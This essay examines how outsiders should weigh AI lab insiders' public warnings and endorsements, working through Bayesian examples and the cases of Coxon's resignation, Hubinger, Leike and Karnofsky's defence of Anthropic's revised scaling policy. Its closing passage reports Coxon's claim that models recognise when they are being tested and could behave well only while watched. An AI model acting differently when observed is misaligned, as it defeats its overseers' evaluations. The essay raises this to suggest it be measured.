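Suppose that 60 percent of lab leaders who privately fear AI would say so in public, and that 5 percent of those who don't fear it would claim to. If an outsider starts at even odds that a leader fears AI, a public warning should raise that chance to 92 percent. If warnings also brought rewards, so that 80 percent of frightened leaders and 40 percent of unafraid ones gave them, the same warning should raise the chance to only 67 percent.

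Alarm can bring several rewards. It can make a lab's products sound powerful, and critics quoted in Axios suspect that it may invite regulation that favours the dominant companies. It can also bring attention. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk after Coxon's post. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to release can also give a lab a reason to keep its most valuable system to itself. Mills reports that staff and outside researchers have debated reserving future models for internal use.

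Asking for regulation may cost a company little if it expects the government to refuse. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. If a new law would cost a lab $10 billion, but asking for it raises the chance that it passes by only one in 10,000, the expected cost of asking is $1 million. The lab might gain more than that in goodwill. An insincere company could therefore make the same request as a sincere one, so the request alone doesn't show which kind of company is making it.

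The part of a warning that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than the part that makes the company look powerful. Hubinger's statement that AI could kill everyone made Anthropic's technology sound formidable. But he added that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, which is a gap in his own area of responsibility. That admission is harder to explain as marketing, although it could also help his team get a bigger budget.

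A reassuring statement can also go against the speaker's interest. A safety researcher who concludes that her specialty matters less than she thought, or a campaigner who says a lab behaved well, deserves the same credence as an executive who admits a danger.

### How many voices are there, and out of how many?

Fortune (2026) counted at least five times since 2023 that lab insiders had quit over safety or issued a joint warning, including Coxon's resignation. The tally counts one person's departure the same as a letter with more than 1,100 signatures, and it leaves out people who left without complaint or stayed because they were satisfied.

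Public warnings from lab employees can become more frequent just because the labs are growing. Suppose one employee in 2,000 resigns with a public warning each year. If the labs' combined staff grows from 2,000 to 20,000, the number of warnings rises from one a year to ten, even though no individual has become more likely to quit. Counts of endorsements can also mislead. Praise for the labs from 30 of their researchers at a conference is weak evidence of what staff think if the companies chose the speakers.

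Several insiders' views may also come from one conversation. Hubinger thanked 19 people, including Benton, Leike and Samuel Marks, for discussing or commenting on the document that he adapted for the public. Hubinger, Benton and Marks all later supported Coxon. They probably influenced one another, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as three independent conclusions. But Leike took part in the same discussions and published a more hopeful essay soon afterwards, so the discussions evidently hadn't made everyone think alike.

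A reader who discounts only the testimony he dislikes can reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose an undecided reader hears five insiders say that a lab is safe and five say that it is dangerous. Each statement is independent of the others and twice as likely to be made if it is true. If he weighs the statements equally, they cancel out. But if he counts the five reassurances as two and a half because those speakers own shares, and never asks what the other five might gain, he ends up 85 percent sure that the lab is dangerous. If he suspected only the critics, he would end up just as sure that it is safe.

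Leike's 2026 optimism deserves some discount because Anthropic employs him. So does his 2024 warning about OpenAI, because he joined Anthropic, one of its main competitors, shortly afterward. Neither fact shows that he was insincere, but a reader who discounts only one of the statements is probably starting from a preferred conclusion.

### How should people listen to guarded speakers?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind advised audiences to assume that company representatives aren't fully candid. The advice is sensible but easy to take too far. A listener may assume that a researcher who sounded hopeful wasn't being fully candid, and conclude that she must be pessimistic.

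In the first Bayesian example, the most a listener could discount her endorsement would be to assume that doubters endorse the strategy as often as believers do. The chance that she believes in it would then stay at 50 percent. It would fall below 50 percent only if doubters endorsed the strategy *more* often than believers, which a critic would have to show. Allowing for guarded speech should move a listener back towards his earlier view, but not past it.

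A listener also can't tell from Nanda's advice what the speaker has left out. It could be a fear of catastrophe, a suspicion that the danger is overblown, or an opinion about a colleague. If the listener can ask only one question, he will probably learn more by asking what evidence would change her mind than by asking how worried she is. She can answer the first question without criticising her employer, and he can later check whether that evidence has appeared.

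Nanda also reminded critics that someone who declines to condemn the race may simply disagree with them. Hubinger and Leike, for example, both work for Anthropic, face similar pressures and have discussed the same evidence. Yet Hubinger stressed how hard the unsolved part of alignment remains, while Leike stressed that alignment increasingly looks solvable. If company pressure explained what both men wrote, their essays should have been more alike. An outsider who had read only Leike's essay might have attributed its optimism to company loyalty, but much of the difference probably comes from how each man judges the evidence.

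### An endorsement: Karnofsky on Anthropic's new policy

Karnofsky's defence of the revised policy in February 2026 is about as thorough as public endorsements from inside a lab get. He had strong reasons to write it whatever he privately thought. He had led the revision, and he is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The fact that he endorsed the policy is therefore weak evidence that he believes in it.

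Other details make it likely that he does. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was excited about it rather than reluctant. He also accepted some blame for the old policy, whose basic idea he had helped develop in 2023 before he joined the company. And the critic who accused Anthropic's staff of misleading him made a statement against interest too when he exempted Karnofsky, whose comments he had found clear and consistent over time.

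Karnofsky admitted that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Under Anthropic's old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced the company to stop or slow down. His admission supports his case for replacing those rules, even though it looks damaging. He added that he didn't think the company had actually made unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can't easily check that.

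GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the change. But it is reporting Anthropic's reasoning and refers readers to Karnofsky's post, so it isn't independent evidence of the pressure. Karnofsky's claim is better supported by its logic, since a rule that makes one answer ruinous will tempt people to give the other.

His forecast that a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals is different, because it concerns politics and competitors, where an Anthropic employee has little advantage over a well-informed outsider. It is also the most convenient belief for a company that wants to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the same revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The two men agree on much of what changed,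 so readers can judge which of them has the better argument without first deciding who is more sincere.

Karnofsky's account is also testable. If the old rules discouraged bad news, the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under the new ones should contain more of it. If those reports are uniformly reassuring for years while staff and outside testers keep finding serious problems, that would be evidence against his account.

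### A warning: Coxon's resignation

Coxon's statement that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" is much stronger evidence of what he believes. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. According to The Next Web, he was leaving the industry, so he had no new employer at a rival lab to please.

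His interests were not entirely clear, since he still held shares in OpenAI. Those shares might rise if his warning worked as advertising for powerful AI, or fall if it led to strict regulation. He also became famous, though few people who resign can count on that. Still, explaining his departure without supposing he was frightened would take an elaborate theory.

It is less clear what his fear shows about Anthropic. He had been there only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. This admission is more credible because it weakened his own case. It is compatible with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly, because he thought that the race itself was reckless and that pressure to win would eventually make labs cut corners. But anyone can make that argument from public facts. His years inside the labs qualify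 him more to report how people there talk than to judge whether the prediction is right.

Axios' editors called the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues "impossible to validate or appraise". That is largely true of the forecast that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but not of everything Coxon said. He called it "just a daily fact" that models know when researchers are testing them, which matters because a model could behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Leike had written in January that such awareness probably played a fairly minor part in the improvement of Anthropic's models in 2025. Both could be right, since the models changed a lot in the eight months between their statements. Outside researchers with access to the newer models could measure how often they recognise a test and whether they behave worse when they don't.
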